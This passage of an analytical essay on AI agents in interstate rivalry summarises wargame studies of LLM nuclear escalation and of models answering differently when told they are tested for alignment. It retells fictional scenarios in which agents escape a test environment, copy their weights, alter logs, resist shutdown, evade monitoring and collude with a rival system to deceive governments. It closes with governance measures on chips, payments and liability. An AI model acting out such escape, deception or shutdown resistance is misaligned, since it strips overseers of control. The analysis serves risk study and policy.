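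If delegation is reversible, two states that have both delegated can agree to stop. Each would gain 1 a month, worth 10 in total at this discount rate, so each would accept a loss of up to 10 to switch back. But neither wants to go first, because a state that holds back alone gets only 1. Switching back also becomes harder over time, because a ministry that has let its analysts go has nobody to take the work back.

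Restraint is harder to sustain when an advantage is irreversible. If the first state to delegate gains a lead its rival can never close, it gets 4 every month from then on, and no threat of later retaliation makes holding back worthwhile. If each government believes the first mover will win permanently, both have a reason to hurry, even if that belief is wrong.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have used wargames to study how agents would treat one another in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight agents ran fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All the agents in a game used the same model, and the researchers tested five models. Each day the agents chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes.

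All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive, and the only one not trained on human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harm. No people played the game for comparison, and all five models are now obsolete.

Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this experiment in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Reducing the randomness of its answers to almost nothing cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature, but they did not measure whether the less escalatory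 agents achieved their countries' objectives. A government that feared looking weak might also remove the instruction to think about de-escalation.

Payne tested newer models in direct competition. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

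| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, and it did this to two of GPT-5.2's attacks. Gemini chose full nuclear war once.

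Payne found that the models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal gesture to complete surrender, even when they were losing. Threats seldom worked. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Two of the results show how an agent could surprise its own government. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back. With a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games. In one, it was mostly restrained for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th. A ministry that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was a cautious adviser. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at the middle levels of escalation it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Such an agent would badly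 serve a government that wanted its rival to believe its assurances.

Later work found much less use of nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models written scenarios from four areas of nuclear policy and asked each to choose one of several courses of action. They collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

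The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Payne counted games, which averaged about 31 decisions each, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The gap between that and the 95 per cent in Payne's games probably reflects the pressure of playing against an opponent that is also escalating. An adviser that looks safe in any one answer can therefore still be dangerous to a state over a long crisis.

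### Comparisons with people

Neither study included human players, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't show that models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared three models with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for targeting.

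The models were poor at imitating how people differ. Their choices hardly changed when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, and the discussions they simulated had little real disagreement. A minister who relied on such a model to predict a particular foreign leader could get a prediction that reflects an average of many people.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students in four training exercises, including one on Taiwan and one on Greenland. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

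Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students' choices fell in the middle of the models' range. The exercise therefore doesn't support the idea that models are always more aggressive than people. Only one group of students played each country or organisation, so the exercise also can't show how often another group would have made the same choices.

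### From a simulation to a real crisis

There are good reasons to think Payne's games overstate the danger. Payne told some of the models that an opportunity might never come again or gave them the role of a declining superpower, and a deadline could make defeat final. Models told to win such a game had little reason to concede. Real governments also intend to keep people involved. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to leave any decision about using nuclear weapons to people.

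That promise doesn't cover the advice those people receive. As Rivera and colleagues warned, officials who rely heavily on an agent can leave it in charge, like the cabinet that approves its adviser's recommendations without reading them. This can happen even if the agent can't launch anything.

Tests can also make models look more peaceful than they would be in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and all 20 models became less willing. Without the sentence, the probability of success was the strongest influence on 17 models. With it, that number fell to eight, and civilian casualties were the strongest influence on the other 12.

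The extra sentence may have indicated which answer the user wanted, so the result doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. But a ministry that announces what it is testing could approve a model based on values that the model applies less strongly in actual use.

Models' choices can also change with the language they reason in, the wording of the prompt and the country they advise. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a crisis over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising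 the United States. Some of that difference may be sound strategy, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An official who asked once would not know whether the advice was typical. These experiments therefore don't establish the probability that a deployed agent would start a war. They are better evidence that a state can't learn how its agent will behave from a single test, another instance of the hidden-information problem.

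### Losing control of a cyber agent

Governments are more likely to let agents act on their own in cyber operations than in nuclear war, because the stakes of each operation are lower and speed matters more. A 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber agents describes systems that could plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human oversight. To meet the report's definition, an agent would have to match what about ten experienced hackers could do with several months and a budget of up to $1 million.

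The researchers suggested 2028 to 2030 as a rough date for such agents. The earlier date assumed that the time horizon for software tasks would double every seven months from about six and a half hours in December 2025. Reaching a month of human working time takes about 4.9 doublings, so the horizon would get there around August 2027 if it doubled every four months, as in METR's more recent plot. Hacking skills may develop at a different pace, and an operation in which one mistake alerts the target needs an agent that succeeds much more than half the time.

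The report describes a fictional case, set in 2029, in which American intelligence officers test an agent designed to hide in foreign networks for weeks without contacting its operators. They give it access to its own weights so that it can practise making backup copies inside a sealed test environment. The agent passes the test, then finds a flaw in the environment and escapes into a classified network. The officers believe they have removed the agent. Months later, an unknown attacker starts breaking into cloud companies around the world, including Chinese ones, using methods the officers recognise.

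In this story, the agent's most useful features also make it hard to recover. An agent that reports to its operators can take new orders, including an order to stop, but its messages might reveal which state sent it. A government that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to build an agent that it can't easily call back. It may also fear that an enemy will find and use a reliable off switch.

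States have lost control of software much simpler than autonomous agents. In 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread around the world, caused damage that the US government put at about $10 billion, and hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Defenders could stop NotPetya once they understood how it worked, because it could only follow its instructions, but an autonomous agent could change its methods in response.

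A capable agent needs expensive chips, unlike a program such as NotPetya, which can run on almost any office computer. The agent would have to rent or steal those chips while several governments tried to shut it down. The researchers therefore consider lasting loss of control unlikely for early versions of such agents. An agent could still do serious harm before anyone stopped it. If it strayed from an ordinary military network into one connected to nuclear command, the other side might think an attack on its missiles had begun.

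### AI as an ordinary tool

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating AI like a separate species with its own interests. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations had to change how they worked. They don't think people will be forced to give up control. They expect that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will be directing and checking it, with familiar safeguards such as audits, monitoring and limits on access.

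On this view, users have their own reasons to insist on control. A business gains nothing from a system that makes costly mistakes, and it will want to test an agent on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. Applied to the delegation game, this view implies that states will notice when f × L is too high and hold back from delegating. If so, the rivalry in the table would push them to delegate only the work that agents can do reliably.

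In that case, the important conflicts of interest are between people. In Robodebt, a government was in conflict with its own citizens, and the software only made the demands cheaper to send. The hackers who used Claude were in conflict with the organisations they spied on and with Anthropic, whose rules they broke. Russian officers chose to attack Ukraine with NotPetya. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power than about AI systems escaping control. They also warn that fear of superintelligence could lead governments to put AI in the hands of a few organisations, which would concentrate power further.

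The wargames fit this account better than their headline results suggest. People wrote the roles, deadlines and victory conditions, and one added instruction more than halved escalation in Elbaum and Panter's experiment. In slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan makes the related point that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. A ministry would deploy a model with its own instructions, documents and staff, and the combination might behave quite differently from the model alone.

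*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that AI is more than a tool even if its adoption is slow, because unlike electricity, which also spread slowly, it can plan how to do a task. The post accepts that many of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. Each player in the delegation game reasons this way, and two governments that both do so will end up with a payoff of 2 each.

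Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and works differently from civilian AI. This is the most important gap for states, and it is also where their argument is weakest. A company finds out within weeks that its agent is losing customers, but an army may not learn how its agents behave in a war until it is fighting one, and it can't test them in small wars before using them in large ones.

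The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack, but people had given them impossible tasks and failed to contain them. Ordinary security engineering might have prevented the attack. A government could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the incident and still doubt that it would take such precautions in a crisis, with a rival's agents already at work in its networks.

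## How AI systems could exploit rivalry between states

A government that finds a rival's agents in its networks will probably assume that they are working for the rival. If the agents are misaligned, they may not be working for any state. An agent that wants as much compute as possible gains the same from a chip in Virginia as from one in Inner Mongolia. Two such agents deployed by rival states could therefore have more in common with each other than with their governments, and they could use the rivalry to get things that neither government would knowingly give them.

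States once had a similar problem with hired soldiers. In *The Prince* (1532), Niccolò Machiavelli complained that mercenary captains fighting for rival Italian cities avoided killing one another's men and released prisoners without ransom. He exaggerated, since hundreds died in some of the battles he described as almost bloodless, but the captains did share an interest in long, safe wars.

### When betraying both sides pays

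Suppose two rival states have an equal chance of winning control of resources worth 100, and each relies on a misaligned agent. An agent that serves loyally keeps resources worth 20 if its state wins and gets nothing if its state loses, so loyal service is worth 10 on average. If the agents instead join forces against both states, they split the 100 equally if they succeed and get nothing if they fail. If their probability of success is s, each can expect 50 × s, which is better than loyal service when s is above 20 per cent.

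The rivalry itself raises s, because each state has a reason to give its agent more compute, weapons and freedom to avoid falling behind. But the calculation assumes that the agents want as much as they can get. An agent with modest aims that its state already satisfied would have no reason to take the risk. Even a greedy agent has some stake in its state's fortunes, since an enemy may bomb or seize a defeated country's data centres, but this gives it a reason to protect the chips and not the government.

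### An alliance across the Pacific

The most detailed account of how such a plot might unfold is a fictional scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It changes *AI 2027*, the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, so that several American companies are almost level, instead of one leading, and the most capable American system, Agent-4, resists attempts to shut it down. The main events take place in late 2027, although the group's median forecast for superhuman AI is later.

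In one hypothetical scenario, Agent-4 is misaligned and expects its developer, OpenBrain, to find out. OpenBrain also relies on it for cybersecurity, so when Chinese hackers try to steal its weights, Agent-4 lets them. The Chinese company DeepCent asks its own system, Deep-1, to study the stolen copy. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and it already runs DeepCent's security and chooses its experiments. It evades the company's monitoring, talks to Agent-4, and agrees to work with it. Agent-4 shares what it knows about AI research, and Deep-1 soon becomes nearly as capable.

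For this to happen, two developers must each have trained a system with long-term aims of its own and put it in charge of the security meant to contain it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without permission, but they all worked for one company and most were copies of one model. There is no public evidence that agents of rival states have worked together against both states.

The scenario also makes the alliance easier than it might be in reality. DeepCent built Deep-1 from an earlier OpenBrain model that China had stolen, so the two systems are closely related. Systems that two countries trained separately might have less in common.

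The American public then learns about Agent-4 from a leak. The government spends a week having Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's system, test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has altered its own logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts can't be certain. The president orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway, and China freezes its copies of Agent-4 as well. By then, Agent-4 has already sent its weights to crypto-mining farms and small cloud companies around the world.

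### An offer to countries that fear falling behind

Agent-4 next publishes its weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims the US shut it down because it refused to serve American dominance. It concedes they shouldn't trust it completely, but argues they should trust Washington even less. It says they can watch it and unplug it whenever they like, and that countries that decline will fall behind those that accept.

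The US threatens to expel the diplomats of any host state and restrict trade with it. It also offers access to Elara-3 and a share of 15 per cent of its AI compute to governments that let American inspectors search their large data centres. Many accept, but more than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse because they would still depend on the US. Those governments start giving Agent-4 minor tasks. Agent-4 meanwhile helps criminal gangs. Governments that use it for law enforcement see crime fall sharply, which gives them a reason to rely on it more.

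Those governments would need chips to run Agent-4. Epoch AI estimates that the US and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure (cited in Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Most other countries could run relatively few copies, so they would gain less from hosting it than Agent-4 promises.

### The host state's choice

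Hosting an untrusted system can still make sense for each country even if it leaves all of them worse off. Suppose ten trailing countries could each gain benefits worth 5 by hosting the system. Each host adds 1 percentage point to the chance that the system escapes everyone's control, which would mean a loss of 100 for every country. The table shows how countries fare compared with a world in which nobody hosts.

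| Number of hosts | Each host | Each country that doesn't host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 10 | −5 | −10 |

Whatever the others do, a country gains 5 by hosting and adds only 1 to its own expected losses. So all ten host, and each ends up 5 worse off than if none had. In general, this happens when

p × L < b < n × p × L

where b is the benefit of hosting, p is the risk that each host adds, L is the loss to each country if the agent escapes control, and n is the number of countries that could host. The trap gets wider as n grows, because each host bears only its own share of a danger it imposes on everyone.

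Some of the benefit may also be an advantage over other trailing countries, which disappears once those countries host too. If that advantage accounts for 3 of the 5, all ten hosts end up 8 worse off. No host would want to stop alone, because it would then fall behind the other nine.

The US could pay countries to refuse. Each would want at least 4, but each refusal lowers the US's own expected loss by only 1. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if the US has more than 400 at stake or other countries share the cost. The compute the US offers in the scenario is such a payment, but the offer does not guarantee access to later, more capable models.

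Agent-4's assurance that hosts can unplug it makes p look smaller, but the assurance becomes less reliable over time, because a government that has let the agent run its cyberdefence can't switch off the agent without shutting down that defence too.

### Fear of losing access

Governments have a recent reason to doubt American promises of access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the order covered even the company's foreign employees, and the US lifted it at the end of the month. Fortune (2026) noted after the reversal that the US still had what amounted to a licensing system for leading models.

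European politicians reacted strongly. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The EU gets more than 80 per cent of its technology from outside the bloc. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

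Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks these fears are overblown. He says the government was reacting hastily to an alleged jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and had no tool other than export controls. But he also reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, asked Washington for guaranteed access to advanced chips and models and didn't get it. Without such a guarantee, a European government has to plan for another cut-off even if it thinks one is unlikely.

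The other half of the host's calculation is the risk, which governments seem to give little thought. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held five days after the order, examines demands for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over how people build and use AI within its borders. In many countries, debates about sovereignty are about dependence on foreign companies and subordination to foreign powers. Rogue agents seem remote, so they have not been central to these debates. In the example's terms, these governments see a large b and hardly consider p.

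Some governments may turn to Chinese open-weight models instead. Within days of the order, Gordon (2026) saw an opening for them in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Reiners thinks they may be irresistible in Europe, despite growing concern there about the security of Chinese technology, because they perform comparably to American models and cost much less to run. This is a mild version of the host's choice, since a government gets a model that nobody can withdraw but has to run weights it can't fully inspect. There is no evidence that these models have long-term aims of their own, so their appeal is evidence of a motive for hosting but tells us little about the danger.

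*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, observed that many states were trying harder to obtain AI that no one else can shut down. This would prevent Washington from shutting down their AI, but it would also leave nobody outside the country able to stop a system that turned out to be dangerous.

Some critics doubt that countries need the most advanced models. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) objects to the idea that Europe should give up almost anything for access to them. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by Nolan, suggests building smaller, more efficient models and says that the fear of being left behind helps the companies that sell the technology. A government that took this view would have less to gain from an offer like Agent-4's. The offer also provides little sovereignty, because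 Agent-4 has learned to prevent anyone from changing its goals.

### How two advisers could feed an arms race

In the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 next set governments against one another. They spread hostile stories about the US through chatbots and tens of thousands of fake accounts. Governments put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drones and missiles, and some threaten to bomb American data centres. In December 2027, an Iranian drone swarm hits one in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The US destroys much of Iran's drone industry but does not escalate further.

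Clancy and Naugle point out that Iran has targeted data centres with drones. It did so without any AI system plotting to provoke the attacks, so this makes attacks by states on such infrastructure more plausible but isn't evidence that an AI would be behind them. The evidence on persuasion is also mixed. Models are persuasive in long conversations, but much less so when they slip an argument into their responses during ordinary use.

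An AI adviser that a government already trusts would find it easier to stoke rivalry than a fake account would. In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the American system tells the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese systems tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments speed up their weapons programmes and give the systems a larger role in them.

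Both advisers could cause a large build-up with modest exaggeration. Suppose each state has 100 missiles and builds as many as it believes the other has. If both advisers overstate the rival's arsenal by 20 per cent, each state builds up to 120, then 144, and after five rounds has about 249. With honest advisers, both would have stayed at 100. After each round, each adviser can point to the rival's real build-up as proof that its last warning was right.

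American officials made a similar mistake without AI in the late 1950s, when they greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. They corrected the estimate in 1961 using satellite photographs. A state could also use such photographs to catch a dishonest AI adviser, but only if people or an independent system interpreted them. In the simulated crises, models often escalated, but none did so to benefit itself at the expense of the country it was playing.

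### Dividing the future

Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of seizing power at only 10 per cent and expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon, so they offer it a deal. They will leave Earth alone in return for most of the resources in space. Deep-2 would get 50 per cent, Agent-4 would get 25 per cent, and Elara-3 would manage the other 25 per cent on behalf of the US and its allies. Elara-3 agrees and then reports the whole discussion to the White House, which decides to go ahead. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments only about an arms-control treaty.

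The American share, 25 per cent, is small for the stronger side. If the US would win a war 90 per cent of the time, the bargaining model implies that it should accept this share only if it expects the war to do it damage worth at least 65 per cent of everything at stake. In the scenario, Elara-3 gives up so much because it wants to prevent deaths and, like the people it represents, dislikes risk. An agent that cares about casualties is easier to threaten than one that doesn't, so alignment can be a disadvantage in this kind of negotiation.

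*AI 2027* describes a similar deal in each of its endings. In the slowdown ending, the misaligned Chinese system, DeepCent-2, approaches the aligned American system, Safer-4, without China's knowledge and admits that it does not care about the country. It is willing to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more of the resources in space. In the race ending, both systems are misaligned and divide control of the future between themselves.

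| Deal | Who gets the resources | Governments that the systems deceive |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Safer-4 gets most of space, DeepCent-2 the rest | China |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A successor that serves both misaligned systems | The US and China |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 25%, Elara-3 25% | China and Agent-4's host states |

All three deals depend on Consensus-1, a new AI that the systems jointly design to enforce their bargain. They persuade governments to install it as the guardian of a peace treaty. In the 2026 version, Consensus-1 runs on chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 per cent of AI compute. They then gradually bring data centres back online, after fitting them with devices that let inspectors confirm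 that nobody is training AI there.

Nobody can now design a successor AI to enforce a compromise between two systems. *AI 2027* acknowledges this in a note, but expects the task to become easy once people can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they choose. Today's agents can inspect a short program, but they can't read another model's weights to confirm what it will do.

The deals also depend on governments not believing one another. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats warn China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They do run tests that Safer-4 designed, but in data centres where DeepCent-2 handles security, and the results show nothing wrong.

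The June order is a small, real example of this distrust. The US cited national security, and the incident did draw attention to what the models could do, but the main reaction abroad, according to Stanford FSI's memo, was alarm at American power over access to them. If Washington warned against a system that competed with American companies, many other countries would probably suspect its motives.

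### Reasons to doubt the scenario

Scenarios can show how events might fit together, but they aren't evidence that the events will happen. If each of the four steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 6 per cent. The similar endings add little support, because the 2026 scenario borrows Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo himself says the pattern of events feels "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He takes it seriously because similar things often happen in his group's tabletop exercises, but his group also designs those exercises.

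However, some of the harm could occur without the whole sequence. A government could host a system it can't control even if that system hadn't conspired with any other. Two AI advisers could exaggerate the threat from each other's countries without having been in contact, perhaps because each had learned that officials reward alarming reports.

Agents that rival states trained might also distrust each other too much to cooperate. The AI Futures Project accepts that each agent's best plan would be to cooperate until it could seize power alone, then turn on its partner. In the scenario, the alliance holds because neither agent can seize power alone while the US is stronger. But Agent-4 hands over its research insights early, and DeepCent then switches off its copies of Agent-4. By that point Deep-2 already has much of what Agent-4 could offer, and it might have abandoned Agent-4 if it had been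 less worried about the US. In Vending-Bench, the model that organised a price cartel was cheating its partners at the same time.

A government could exploit this distrust by rewarding an agent that reports a plot. In the earlier example, if the plot had a 40 per cent chance of success, joining it would be worth 20 to each agent, so a reward worth more than 20 would make reporting it the better choice. The agent would have to believe that the government would give the reward, which is another commitment problem.

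Governments might also unite against a common threat. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries, even while aiming thousands of them at each other. In *AI 2027*, news of Agent-4 leads European countries, India, Israel, Russia and China to demand a pause, but the race continues because the American president believes he is winning. Kokotajlo's team has since described a better outcome in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the US and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is the team's recommendation, not a forecast.

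Governments would first have to agree that there was a threat. In the 2026 scenario, an AI system accidentally kills four hospital patients. One reader doubted that the public would care, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 accidental deaths to cause such a shift in policy. Stanford FSI's memo offers a slightly more hopeful view, suggesting that countries' interests could converge if widely available models began to cause serious harm across borders.

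A useful agreement might at first need only the US and China. If both refused to run a system like Agent-4, and could keep it off their own machines, it would be left with roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

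## How states could limit competing agents

The United States and China would have to refuse to run agents like Agent-4 and also stop everyone else on their territory from running them, including people who rent a single chip and tell nobody what it is for. A government can try to do this through an agent's chips, its money or the people responsible for it, and it can ask other governments to do the same.

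### Chips and data centres

Every agent runs on a physical machine, which the police can seize if they find it. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because large data centres are hard to hide, governments can count chips and deny them to buyers, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

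The US extended its chip controls in November 2026. Exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in third countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close this gap (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many buyers that have a US headquarters or parent company.

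The part about renting depends on where a customer is headquartered and how much computing it uses. A self-sovereign agent has no headquarters. The agent in the earlier worked example rents one chip, which is unlikely to count as significant, and a thousand agents like it could spread their accounts over fifty companies. Export controls work better against a customer that needs tens of thousands of chips working together, for instance to train a new model, because it can't split its order as easily.

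After a government finds the machines running an agent, it has to shut the agent down. If the company that owns the machines cooperates, it can close the agent's account within minutes. If the company doesn't, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power quickly. Officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and even then backup power could keep a data centre running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection.

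An agent could transfer itself to other hardware in much less time than that, since its 54 gigabytes of weights would take about seven minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power when a moderately dangerous system was running on identifiable hardware. The group criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system while neglecting how to carry out the decision.

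### Payments and identity

A government can also try to keep an agent from using its money. It could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024. In Hyperdimensional, Ball similarly argues against anonymous accounts with access to large amounts of computing.

Customer identity checks don't reveal whether a person or an agent is using an account. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents* recommends a proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues to give agents IDs before deployment, so that others can trace what they do. But an agent that can pass for a person has no reason to show an ID that might get it turned away. Ball therefore thinks people would need unique identifiers too, which many Americans would resist.

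An agent could also pay someone to open an account for it. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform where agents already hire people for tasks in the physical world. Paying someone $100 a month for the use of their name would add less than 5 per cent to the $2,160 the agent spends on its chip. Governments can prosecute people who lend their names this way, as they prosecute those who lend bank accounts to money launderers, but the agent could easily recruit others at that price.

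Cryptocurrency services are harder to control. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixed users' coins to hide where they came from. Many people stopped using it, but the contracts kept running. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody owned or could change the contracts, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) argue that agents can inherit this resistance to being overridden from the decentralised systems they run on.

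Payment controls can work without stopping every payment, because evading them costs money. An agent that earns $3.50 an hour and pays $3 for its chip would lose money if it had to spend another 60 cents an hour on disguises and middlemen. An agent that earns $30 an hour from blackmail could easily absorb that cost. The controls could therefore drive out agents doing low-paid, lawful work while leaving the criminal ones in operation.

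### Making someone pay for the damage

Liability gives the people who build, own or release agents a reason to be careful. It can work even if no government finds an agent before it does harm, but somebody has to sue or prosecute afterwards.

US law is unclear about who is liable when a company's AI agents break into a computer without instructions. The main anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits such cases badly because it mostly covers people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without permission. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that many experts and policymakers want AI companies to face consequences, but that existing laws may not provide a clear answer. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group in California, the White House has recommended that US states not hold developers liable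 when third parties use their models unlawfully.

Even clear liability rules would have little effect on people who can't pay for the damage they cause. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Suppose a hobbyist with $50,000 wants to release an agent that has a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, but he can't lose more than his $50,000, so his expected payment is $5,000. He'll release the agent if doing so is worth more than that to him. A company with $50 million could pay for all the damage, so its expected payment would be the full $1 million.

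A law could require anyone who releases an agent to buy insurance first. An insurer would charge a hobbyist about $1 million, which he couldn't pay. But he might ignore the requirement, and a criminal certainly would. The threat of prison would be more likely to deter someone who releases agents as performance art, if he lives in a country that will prosecute him.

### Why havens matter

A haven is a place where agents can run with little interference, because the government permits them, doesn't care or can't stop them. An agent that can move will choose the country where it can run most cheaply. Its cost per hour is then

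c = the lowest value of (r + e) in any country with chips to spare

where r is the local rent and e is the average cost of avoiding or recovering from enforcement there. Suppose that chips cost $3 an hour in 20 countries that ban self-sovereign agents, and that enforcement costs an agent another $5. One country without a ban charges $4. The agent moves there, so all the effort of the other 20 governments has raised its costs by $1 instead of $5. A ban is only as strong as the least willing jurisdiction with enough compute.

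Governments have some room to act because agents need enough compute to run. A haven with 5,000 chips can host only 5,000 agents that use one chip each, and competition among them will push up the rent until the poorest leave. Other countries can limit how many chips the haven gets. Few people consider full technological self-sufficiency feasible, according to Stanford FSI, so most havens would have to keep importing hardware. A host state may still find the agents' fees and help worth having, especially if it thinks its neighbours will accept the agents if it doesn't.

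An earlier attempt at a haven for computers failed. In 2000 a company called HavenCo began renting out servers on Sealand, an old wartime fort off the English coast whose occupants claimed to be an independent state. According to James Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), the company attracted few customers and fell out with its hosts. It also relied on network connections that were subject to the laws of the countries they passed through. A real state with its own power stations and cables would be a much better host, although it would still need other countries to connect to it.

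Agents in a haven also have to earn money, often from customers elsewhere. Governments could forbid their own companies to pay unregistered agents, much as many now collect extra tax from multinationals whose profits a tax haven has barely taxed. Neither measure needs the haven's consent, because each applies to business within the government's own jurisdiction. But a payment ban would again work better against lawful agents than against criminals, because ransomware victims don't choose to do business with an agent.

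### What open-weight models add

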